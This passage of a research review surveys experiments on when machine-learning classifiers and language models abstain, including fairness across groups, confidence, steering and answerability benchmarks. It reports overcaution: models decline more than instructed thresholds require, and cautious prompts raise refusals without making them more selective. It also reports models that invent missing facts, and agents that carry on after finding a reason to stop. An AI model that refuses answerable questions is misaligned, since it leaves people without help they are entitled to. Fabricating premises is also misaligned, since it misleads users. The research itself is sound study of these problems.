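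Some groups suffer from too many abstentions and not from confident errors. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention based on confidence falls hardest on small subgroups, where the data leave a wide range of possible answers. It proposes settling such cases by reference to the larger groups that contain them, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out any consistent answer. (Deliberate abstention on a chosen group, which Rabanser and Papernot also warn about, has the same effect.)

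### Training for equal accuracy

Because the harm grows with the accuracy gap at full coverage, Jones and colleagues tried to close that gap first. They used *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, which trains a model to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest. Group DRO requires group labels for all training examples, but not for new inputs.

On the five datasets, accuracy in the worst group now rose as coverage fell, at about the same rate as in the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. On MultiNLI, the accuracy of two groups still dropped when the system answered only about 20% of inputs. The researchers checked the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 had the wrong label, so some of the model's confident "errors" were correct answers.

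Results on other measures are less favorable. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) applied group DRO to MIMIC, another collection of chest X-rays. The model missed 89% of positive cases of rare conditions at a fixed decision threshold and 81% with a decision rule designed for rare conditions.

### Calibration within each group

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, aim for scores calibrated within each group. Accuracy on a group's answered inputs then equals their average confidence. That average rises with the threshold, so accuracy must rise in every group. Bu and colleagues prove this for two-class problems, and the same for *precision*, the share of positive answers that are correct. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) has a similar result for models that predict numbers.

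To approach this condition, they train a separate predictor for each group on top of shared internal features. They penalize features when a group's own predictor does better than a randomly chosen group's predictor. If the penalty reaches zero, knowing the group doesn't improve predictions made from the features. As with group DRO, only the training data need group labels.

The table gives the difference in precision between the two groups, averaged over all coverages. Lower is better.

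| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Bu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data, income by sex) | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

Their method had the smallest gap on all four datasets. On the X-rays, group DRO produced a wider gap than standard training did. On Adult, their method narrowed the gap but lowered overall accuracy, which fell from an average of 0.931 across coverages to 0.887. They had made that dataset harder by keeping only 50 of the high earners of one sex.

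The proof defines groups by the attribute alone, such as all X-rays without a device, so it doesn't cover Jones and colleagues' groups, which also depend on the correct answer. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, the machine meets Bu and colleagues' condition exactly and still misses every patient with fluid for whom it gives an answer. Precision doesn't measure those misses either. On CheXpert-device, low precision comes from false alarms about patients who have a device but no fluid, so a smaller gap in precision isn't evidence that the model finds more untreated patients.

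### Constraints on who gets an answer

A designer can also leave the model unchanged and constrain when it abstains. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) propose a method for this in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*. The designer sets the share of each group that gets an answer, and positive answers must be equally common among the answered members of every group. They prove that the best rule under these constraints abstains when a person's estimated probability falls within a band whose position and width differ by group.

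Fitting these bands requires data labeled by group but not by correct answer, which makes it easier to collect enough examples from a minority. But the system has to know the group of every person it assesses. It could give an answer for one loan applicant and abstain on another with the same estimated chance of repaying, purely because they belong to different groups. Such an abstention is a poor guide to how hard the case is. The constraint also equalizes the groups' rates of positive answers rather than their accuracy. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that the method assumes people will handle the declined cases accurately and fairly.

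In *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) also require that no group's accuracy fall below its original level. This requirement targets the pattern on CelebA. They choose which training examples to decline by solving an optimization problem with these constraints.

### Overlapping and unknown groups

A model can perform well on average for women and for the elderly but poorly for elderly women. In *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, Casacuberta and Kanade (2025) let the designer list many overlapping groups. They start from a forecast that is calibrated overall and correct on average within each part of a group that a simple rule can pick out. The system answers only when the forecast is close to 0 or 1. They prove that, in every listed group, the system declines to answer at most slightly more often than the best error-free selective predictor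 built from the same simple rules, even if the best predictor is different for each group.

The guarantee on errors is weaker because it limits errors only across all inputs combined, so small groups can still have high error rates. The groups must also be recognizable from the input, so the list can't include "patients with undetected fluid". Casacuberta and Kanade tested the method only on synthetic data, with ten groups of roughly 400 points each. The method's single predictor for all ten groups did about as well as conformal predictors trained separately for each group.

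If nobody has recorded the groups, a second model can sometimes infer them. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) measured how often the sets of answers returned by conformal methods contained the right one. Setting a separate threshold for each group helped the worst group far more than changing the training did, and for some methods it still helped when a model inferred the groups.

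The improvement came partly from less definite answers. For CLIP on Waterbirds, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. There are only two labels, so a set with both amounts to an abstention. The study also cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people used such sets to make decisions. Equalizing how often the sets contained the right answer produced the largest disparity in outcomes of any rule in the experiment.

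Guessing the groups still requires knowing which ones to look for. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups of medical images on which a model performed unusually well or badly, and found larger performance differences between them than between the groups in the patients' records. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, partly because the condition was more common in some than in others. In one group, the model detected 98% of the patients who had the condition but correctly cleared only 2% of those who didn't. The study didn't test abstention, but a hospital that adjusted its thresholds only for the groups in its records would have no threshold specific to that group.

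## Experiments on language models: does abstention follow difficulty or the model's own confidence?

In the experiments on classifiers, researchers used an outside threshold to choose which answers to withhold, so they knew why the system abstained. A language model can also abstain on its own, and researchers then need an experiment to find the cause. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model abstains because a question is hard or because its own confidence is low.

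### Four phases with the same questions

The questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of about 4,000 short factual questions that are difficult for models. The researchers made them multiple-choice by having a small language model write three wrong options for each: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For a question about who won an engineering award, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate". They tested four models on 1,000 of these questions, focusing on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

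- In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four options. The probability it gave to its choice, after temperature scaling, served as its confidence score.
- In the second, it saw the same questions with a fifth option, which meant abstaining.
- In the third, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it decided.
- In the fourth, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated level.

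To measure difficulty, the researchers ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question, with the options in a different order each time, and took the share of runs that were correct. This score is GPT-4o's success rate, so it measures model-relative difficulty, although the paper calls it objective and model-agnostic. The same score calculated from 20 runs of Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-4o's. Nobody measured how people do on these questions, so the experiment can't show whether abstention follows intrinsic difficulty.

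### What predicts an abstention

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of abstaining change with each predictor. Its *pseudo-R²* is 0 if a predictor does no better than knowing the overall abstention rate, and approaches 1 as prediction becomes perfect. For GPT-4o, each predictor alone gave these results:

| Predictor | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the first phase | 0.106 |
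| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording of the question | 0.017 |
| How closely Wikipedia summaries match the question | 0.005 |

With all the predictors in one regression, the standardized effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by 63%. In a regression with only confidence and difficulty, the effect of difficulty was marginal (p = 0.053).

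Difficulty may still matter, because a hard question may lower the model's confidence and so lead it to abstain. Holding confidence fixed would then remove this indirect effect. The 0.019 includes it, and is therefore more useful to someone who sees an abstention and wonders whether the question was hard, but it is very small. Even confidence explains only a modest part of the decision, and all the predictors together reach a pseudo-R² of 0.139.

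The results were less consistent across the other models. Once confidence was included, difficulty did not help predict abstention for Qwen 80B and helped only a little for DeepSeek 671B. Difficulty still had a clear effect for Gemma 3. At equal confidence, Gemma 3's odds of abstaining on a question that GPT-4o always got right were less than half its odds on one that GPT-4o always missed.

### How many declined questions the models would have got right

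In the second phase, GPT-4o answered 30.0% of questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined 56.6%. Although it declined more than half the questions, its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, only slightly above the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer everything.

The model gave 637 correct answers in the first phase, and 300 remained after it was allowed to decline. If its answers didn't otherwise change between the phases, it would have got 337 of the 566 declined questions right. Its rejection precision, the share of declined questions it would have got wrong, was then about 40%, compared with 36% for declining at random.

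The same calculation works for the other models. The last column shows the rejection precision of a perfect ranking, which is below 100% when a model declines more questions than it would get wrong.

| Model | Error rate when it must answer | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions | Rejection precision | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.3% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 40% | 64% |
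| Gemma 3 27B | 44.9% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 32.3% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 34% | 39% |
| Qwen 80B | 34.2% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 41% | 78% |

(The paper's supplement prints higher accuracies for Gemma and Qwen, and a coverage of 83% for DeepSeek. These don't match its own counts of correct, wrong and declined questions, which the table uses.)

All four models did only slightly better than chance. Their confidence may be a poor guide to correctness, or they may make poor use of it. The usual measure of how well a score ranks answers is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

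On the 1,000 test questions, GPT-4o's confidence had an AUROC of 0.746, according to the paper's supplement. The main text gives 0.90, but that figure comes from the separate questions used for calibration, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is probably the better guide, since Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found 0.742 on 2,000 questions of the same kind. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a simple threshold on confidence would reach about 82% accuracy at GPT-4o's coverage with an AUROC of 0.746, and about 94% with 0.90. GPT-4o's own decisions reached 69.1%, which suggests that it made poor use of a fairly good signal.

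One reason for caution about this conclusion is that some answers changed once GPT-4o could abstain. Its first choice remained the most probable of the four real options on only 82% of questions. If the changes had produced a net gain of 24 correct answers among the questions it answered, its rejection precision would have been no better than chance. A net loss would mean that the 40% figure is too low.

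The other problem is the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct option. Some abstentions may therefore reflect a belief that the right answer was missing, rather than doubt about which option was best.

### Newer models, with the answer held fixed

Kumaran's follow-up removes the first problem. The model first answers the question. In a later step, it receives that answer and either shows it to a user or replaces it with "I don't know". The answer can't change between the steps, so the researcher knows whether each withheld answer was right.

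GPT-4o withheld 65.1% of its correct answers and 84.6% of its wrong ones. Its rejection precision was 42.5%, again against a base error rate of 36.3%. That precision is similar to the earlier result, but GPT-4o now declined 72% of questions, and at that rate even a perfect ranking would reach only 50%. Its accuracy on the remaining questions was 80%, where a threshold on its confidence would have given about 86% under the bell-curve assumption. GPT-4o therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the improvement that threshold would have given, compared with less than a third in the earlier experiment. Models may judge an answer better when they decide about it separately, or the changed answers may have hidden part of the benefit in the earlier experiment.

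The next table shows the same calculation for all four models that Kumaran tested without step-by-step reasoning. Kumaran used the science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question.

| Model | SimpleQA: base error rate | SimpleQA: declined | SimpleQA: rejection precision | MMLU-Pro: base error rate | MMLU-Pro: declined | MMLU-Pro: rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
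| GPT-4o | 36% | 72% | 43% | 68% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 68% | 51% | 71% | 83% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% | 15% | 47% | 51% | 6% | 81% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 35% | 9% | 51% | 57% | 31% | 75% |

Gemma 4 has the best figure, 81% against a base rate of 51%, but it comes from only 32 declined questions. Gemma 3 declined most of MMLU-Pro, and its choice of which questions to decline was barely better than chance.

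How often a model declines also depends heavily on how the researcher asks. Gemma 3 declined to answer 27% of SimpleQA questions when abstaining was a fifth option, and 68% when it reviewed its own answer. When Kumaran removed the warning from the prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The questions were no easier, so the warning caused at least half of the abstentions under the first prompt.

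Kumaran also tested four models that reason step by step before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B, and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode. Their accuracy on four tests ranged from 7% to 94%. In all 16 combinations of model and test, the model declined more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, by 5 to 26 percentage points. These reasoning models show the same partial link between abstention and error, although none is among the strongest now available.

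### Changing a model's confidence from inside

A regression can't prove that low confidence causes abstention, because something else might cause both. The third phase of the original experiment tested for a causal link using *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs.

The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B had high confidence and 25 on which it had low confidence. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets didn't differ in accuracy. They subtracted the average internal activity on the low-confidence set from the average on the high-confidence set. Then they added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

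Gemma declined 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. These are averages over 11 of the network's layers.

Accuracy changed little by comparison. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them. If steering left the answers themselves unchanged, Gemma was right on about 51% of the questions it had previously declined and now answered. That is only eight points lower than on the questions it answered throughout, and about twice the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

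The researchers next used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence level. These shares are approximate because the parts don't add up exactly in a logistic regression. Controlling for difficulty raised the first share to 71.0%.

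The 67.1% is less informative than it seems because the intermediate step includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. The measure is therefore close to the decision itself. The steering direction has a similar weakness. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent "abstain" and not only "unsure".

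Still, the experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention and can be changed without changing the questions. Difficulty may still influence that state in normal use. Similarly, warming a thermostat with your hand turns off the heating, even though the thermostat normally responds to the temperature of the room. Separately, Gemma 3's confidence was only weakly linked to its chance of error, with an AUROC of 0.631.

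### Confidence that a model states in words

The researchers also showed each model its first-phase answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o's stated confidence was hardly related to whether its answer was right (AUROC 0.546), but it helped to predict abstention. Adding it to a regression that already contained the confidence score and the other predictors raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. It also improved the prediction for the other three models.

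So the models' abstentions depend partly on something that has little to do with correctness, which may be one reason their rejection precision is low. In Kumaran's follow-up, GPT-4o rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the rating predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.84 but correctness with only 0.60. Stated confidence on the ten-step scale was also the better predictor of abstention in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and test.

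Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. A simpler explanation is that any noisy estimate of correctness predicts decisions based on it better than it predicts correctness itself. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the probability-based score explained. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

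This test can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from an ordinary self-assessment error that carries over into the decision. Under the simpler explanation, as Kumaran sets it out, the model abstains when its noisy estimate falls below a threshold. Because the noise affects the decision, it should predict abstention but not correctness, as the remainder does. Either way, part of what drives an abstention is unrelated to whether the answer was wrong.

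Kumaran also examined when the decision to abstain forms. A simple classifier used Gemma 4's internal activity from just after the model had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. It predicted later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. With activity from the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the AUROC for abstention was only 0.68. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears after the model has read the options and answered. This suggests that abstention does not depend on the question alone, although the options can also make a question hard.

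### When the prompt sets the threshold

In the fourth phase of the original experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. It abstained more as the threshold rose. Its confidence from the first phase and the threshold had about equal effects on the decision (1.09 and 1.03 in standardized terms), and difficulty had almost none (0.05).

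But GPT-4o didn't apply the rule as written. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any stated level below 80%. According to the fitted regression, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated level was 46%. This level was 54% for Gemma 3, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, so all four were more cautious than the instruction required at this confidence.

GPT-4o also shifted very gradually from answering to abstaining as the stated level rose. At a given confidence, the level had to rise by about 86 points to take the chance of abstaining from 20% to 80%. With a shift that gradual, many abstentions fall on questions where the model's confidence is well above the stated level. Each ten-point rise in the level improved accuracy on the questions it still answered by only about one percentage point.

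With the original instruction, Gemma 3 abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. Their results therefore show that a prompt can make Gemma follow a threshold, not that it normally would.

These instructions state how sure the model must be to answer. A separate question is whether models choose a suitable threshold themselves when they know the penalty for an error.

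### Caution changes how often models refuse more than what they refuse

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, compared 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first let each model refuse questions, then asked it the refused questions again with an instruction to answer everything. This gave them an answer to each declined question, which most studies of abstention lack.

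The *Refusal Index*, estimated from the two passes, measures how closely a model's refusals follow the difficulty of the questions for that model. It is the rank correlation between the model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no relation.

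On a test of factual recall based on Wikipedia, five models had an average index of 0.48. Under the statistical model that Pan and colleagues use, a language model with an index of 0.5 that would get half of all questions wrong and refuses 30% of them would have a rejection precision of about 75%, against a chance level of 50%.

Pan and colleagues also tested five models on SimpleQA under four sets of instructions, ranging from bold to cautious. The standard deviation of the refusal rate across instructions averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the Refusal Index. Gemma 3 12B's Refusal Index was less stable than the others', at 23%. Telling a model to be careful mostly changes its threshold for refusing and has little effect on how it ranks the questions.

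More accurate models aren't reliably better at choosing what to refuse. Differences in accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index across models. The developer mattered more. The Claude models had the highest scores, while all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower than expected from their accuracy. Pan and colleagues suspect that differences in training data and methods are responsible, but they didn't test this.

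## Experiments on questions that have no good answer

Naming the wrong author for a real novel is a different failure from naming any author for a novel that doesn't exist. A better-informed model would avoid the first by giving the right name, but a model can avoid the second only by declining or pointing out the problem. If the model declines, it makes sense for the user to take a sound but hard question to a specialist, while an unsound question needs to be changed.

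Most confidence scores estimate whether an answer is right. An answer to an unsound question is never right, so one might expect a good score to be low for these answers as well as for wrong answers to sound questions.

### Confidence and answerability in the same models

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered up to 300 questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no determinate answer, many of them philosophical. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Wagner sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and the unanswerable ones. The models correctly answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions.

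Wagner trained simple classifiers on two kinds of data. One was output confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the answer's words and the model's uncertainty about the first word. The other was the model's internal activity after it read the question and before it answered. The table gives the range of AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) across the five models.

| What the classifier used | Right answers against wrong ones | Answerable questions against unanswerable ones |
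|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

So output confidence is of some use for predicting whether an answer is right, but of very little use for predicting whether the question has an answer. On a standardized scale, the average confidence of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. The last two are too close to tell apart, so a threshold on confidence rejects both groups at about the same rate. The internal score separated answerable from unanswerable questions but barely separated right from wrong answers. It averaged 0.90 and 0.86 for the two answerable groups and −0.90 for the unanswerable one.

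The internal classifier might group correctly and wrongly answered questions together only because both were labeled "answerable" in training. Wagner tested this by leaving all the wrongly answered questions out of the training data. The new classifier still separated the wrongly answered questions from the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

### How much of the signal is wording

The figures for internal activity are less impressive given that a classifier using only the question's word counts, with no language model, reaches 0.87 on SelfAware. The benchmark's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in vocabulary and subject. A classifier can therefore do well by recognizing a philosophical question, even if the model has not detected any problem with it.

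CREPE is a harder test. It consists of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Word counts reach only 0.59 there. Wagner scored 500 sound and 500 unsound questions with each model:

- Output confidence was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58.
- Asking the model directly whether the question had a false premise gave 0.43 to 0.67.
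- Internal activity gave 0.69 to 0.73, or 0.74 to 0.78 with a simpler way of reading it.

Some internal signal survives, but using a signal of about 0.7 means leaving many sound questions unanswered. Wagner set a threshold on it so that a model would answer at most 15% of the false-premise questions, and checked the limit with a binomial bound. On test questions, Llama 3.1 8B then answered 8% of the unsound questions but only 25% of the sound ones.

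If a quarter of all questions are unsound, as in CREPE, then 9% of the questions the system answers are unsound, compared with 29% of those it declines. The filter works fairly well at keeping unsound questions out of the set it answers, but a refusal gives almost no information about whether a question was sound.

Different kinds of defect may not share a single internal signal. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that classifiers transferred well between datasets where questions were unanswerable for the same reason, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 for maths problems with missing information. In conversations, however, classifiers trained on internal activity were no better than word counts at telling when the user had supplied enough information. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) reports a clear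 internal difference between answerable and unanswerable maths problems in three models, but none for factual questions. It used only ten pairs of factual questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Output confidence can sometimes indicate whether a question is answerable. When Wagner asked Gemma about real and invented countries, the model's confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner attributes this to lower confidence on names the model identifies as fictional. A false premise about a familiar subject doesn't lower confidence in this way.

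### Telling a model to check the premise

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to check the question's premises. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises from CREPE. Wagner then added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. With that instruction, the model challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. In reply to one of the sound questions, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

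This resembles the effect of prompting a model to be cautious, which makes it refuse more often but not much more selectively. The model could be selective only if it could tell which premises were false, and the direct check had already shown that it mostly couldn't.

Wagner got better results by using the internal score to choose which questions got the extra instruction. When 35% of questions got it, Llama challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. With equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. Wagner overstates this gain by describing it as a rough tripling of precision.

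A justified challenge can still contain a bad correction. Of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises under the new prompt, an automatic check matched only 53% with the correction recorded in CREPE. (Some of the others may have been good corrections in different words.)

### Separate limits for the two failures

Since the two scores detect different failures, Wagner gave each its own threshold. The system answers only if the question looks answerable and the model is confident in its answer. It may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions, and at most 50% of the answerable questions it would get wrong. Within those limits, it should correctly answer as many questions as possible.

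The table gives the share of these last questions that each rule answered on SelfAware, where the rule met both limits.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence only | 31% | Failed |
| Threshold on answerability only | 44% | 35% |
| Both thresholds | 75% | 47% |
| One score learned from both signals | 81% | Failed |

In Wagner's tables, two rules met the limits at 14 billion parameters. One used both thresholds, and the other used only the threshold on answerability and had lower coverage. Wagner writes, however, that only the rule with both thresholds met them.

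The test sets contained only 16 questions that Llama got right and 17 that Qwen got right, so the gap between 75% and 81% is a single question. The rule with both thresholds failed on the other three models, and it did not meet a limit on wrong answers stricter than 50% on any model. The results are also for SelfAware, where a question's wording largely reveals whether it can be answered. I expect the rule to decline far more often on questions like those in CREPE.

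With two thresholds, the designer can see which one a question missed when the system abstains, and can show the user a different message for each. A system that uses a single learned score may answer more questions, but the designer can't tell from the score which problem caused an abstention.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of answerability and combines 20 datasets. They cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the question is a matter of opinion, the user's intent is unclear, the context lacks a necessary fact, or the answer has changed since the model's training. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

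A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, whether by saying "I don't know", adding a caveat, explaining why the question can't be answered, or answering only part of it. A small language model classifies the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, which is how often the tested model abstains on questions that call for abstention.

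The last of the six situations differs from the others because a question whose answer has recently changed still has a correct answer, which a model with newer training data could give. Declining such a question reflects the limits of a particular model. An average over all 20 datasets therefore combines questions that have no good answer with questions that are only hard for some models.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. Their abstention fell even on maths problems with missing information, although the training had aimed to improve maths. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason raised its accuracy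 but not its abstention.

The reasoning often contained doubts, but the model gave a definite answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a payphone problem that omits the initial price per minute. A model may identify the omission within a few sentences, then make up a price and calculate the cost of the call. Qwen3 4B still answered more than 40% of the time after explicitly noting a missing premise.

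Li and Gu then trained this model for ten steps on the payphone problem alone, to behave as it did when a prompt told it to abstain on unanswerable questions. Its success on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 91% to 87%. Training on the same problem with the price restored did not help. Ten steps on one problem could hardly have taught the model to recognize missing information in history and science, so it probably already had much of that ability but wasn't using it. When such a model answers a question, that is poor evidence that the question is sound.

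### Newer models

Models released since then still miss many unsound questions. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran three commercial models on six of the AbstentionBench datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 abstained on 56% to 67% of questions with false premises and on 62% to 68% of maths problems with missing information. (The percentages suggest samples of only a few dozen questions.)

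Two studies of models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions found similar problems. In some *AgentAbstain* (2026) tasks, a reason to stop appeared only after the model had started work. Across 15 models, the share of runs in which the model came across that reason and carried on ranged from 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 34% for Kimi K2.5. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, found that more reasoning effort lowered abstention across the GPT-5.4 family. Abstention also depended on what was wrong with the instruction. Models abstained on 41% of instructions about an object that wasn't there, but on fewer than 3% of those that could refer to more than one object.

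Some models seem to be getting better at challenging nonsensical prompts. Arena describes a benchmark in which three language models judge whether a response pushes back against such a prompt. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, after which Claude models began to challenge more than 70% of them. A high rate alone may not show that a model can recognize nonsense, since in Wagner's experiment Llama challenged 74% of false premises but also most of the sound ones.

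Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* by testing matched pairs. They gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. One version of each question included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one.

| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed |
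|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the correct answer raised the eight models' abstention rates by an average of only 5 percentage points, while their usual abstention rates differed by as much as 63 points. When half the questions had no correct option, 54% of Astra's abstentions were on those questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

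The test is demanding because recognizing that no option is right takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. This makes it hard to separate whether a question is answerable from how difficult it is for the model. In a maths problem, by contrast, what is missing is visible in the text. Some questions may also be faulty, since no Arctic specialist checked them.

### Training a system to decline ambiguous cases

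A designer can also train a system to decline ambiguous inputs, even when it would answer them correctly. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this for videos of vesicles, tiny sacs of membrane about the size of a cell. The program has to judge whether two vesicles are still joined by a thin neck, which a flat image may not show. Most of the videos' measurements came from a simulator, so the researchers knew how much they had degraded the evidence in each case. They labelled a case ambiguous if the degradation was at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

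One selector was trained to decline likely errors. A second was also trained to decline ambiguous cases that the program got right, each counting 62% as much as an error. Both selectors used the same predictions and aimed to decline 20% of cases. The last column is calculated from the program's error rate of 8.9% when it had to answer every case.

| What the selector learned to decline | Selective risk | Declined cases that were ambiguous | Rejection precision |
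|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4.0% | 42% | 28% |
| Errors and ambiguous cases | 4.6% | 63% | 26% |

The second selector's abstentions were a much better sign of ambiguity and a slightly worse sign of error. Someone who compared only selective risk would prefer the first selector and miss this difference.

The ambiguity labels weren't enough by themselves. When Jhawar and colleagues gave them to a selector built on an ordinary ensemble, 35% of its abstentions fell on ambiguous cases, the same as without the labels. Their own program learns one model of how joined vesicles move and another for separate ones, then compares how well each predicts the next frame. If both predict it about equally well, the evidence doesn't favour either answer. The ordinary ensemble gave the selector no comparable information.

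However, "ambiguous" is the simulator's label and doesn't mean unanswerable. When the program had to answer the ambiguous cases, it was right 87% of the time. A test on 11 real pairs of vesicles is too small to show much. The program answered eight correctly and declined three, including the only separate pair, which it would otherwise have called joined.

### One signal and two causes

Even with a perfect confidence score, an abstention would not reveal whether the question has no answer or the model would have got it wrong. Suppose the score ranks all correct answers above all other answers, and the system gives only the correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B got 42% of the answerable SelfAware questions right. If half of all questions are unanswerable, then out of every 100 questions the system declines 50 that have no answer and 29 that the model would have got wrong. When the system abstains, there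 is therefore a 63% chance that the question has no answer.

If only 5% of questions are unanswerable and the same model is just as accurate on the rest, the system declines 5 unanswerable questions and 55 that the model would have missed. The chance that a declined question is unanswerable therefore falls to 8%. The score can separate answers that would be right from all the others, but the proportion of hard to unanswerable questions among those others depends on the mix of questions people ask.

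Separating the two causes requires a second source of information, such as an answerability score that works on the questions being asked. A user can sometimes get this information by changing the question. If the system gives a dose after the user adds the dog's weight to the prompt, it probably declined because the weight was missing. A false premise is harder to find this way, because the user doesn't know which part of the question to change.

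## Experiments on costs and training: does abstention follow the price of error?
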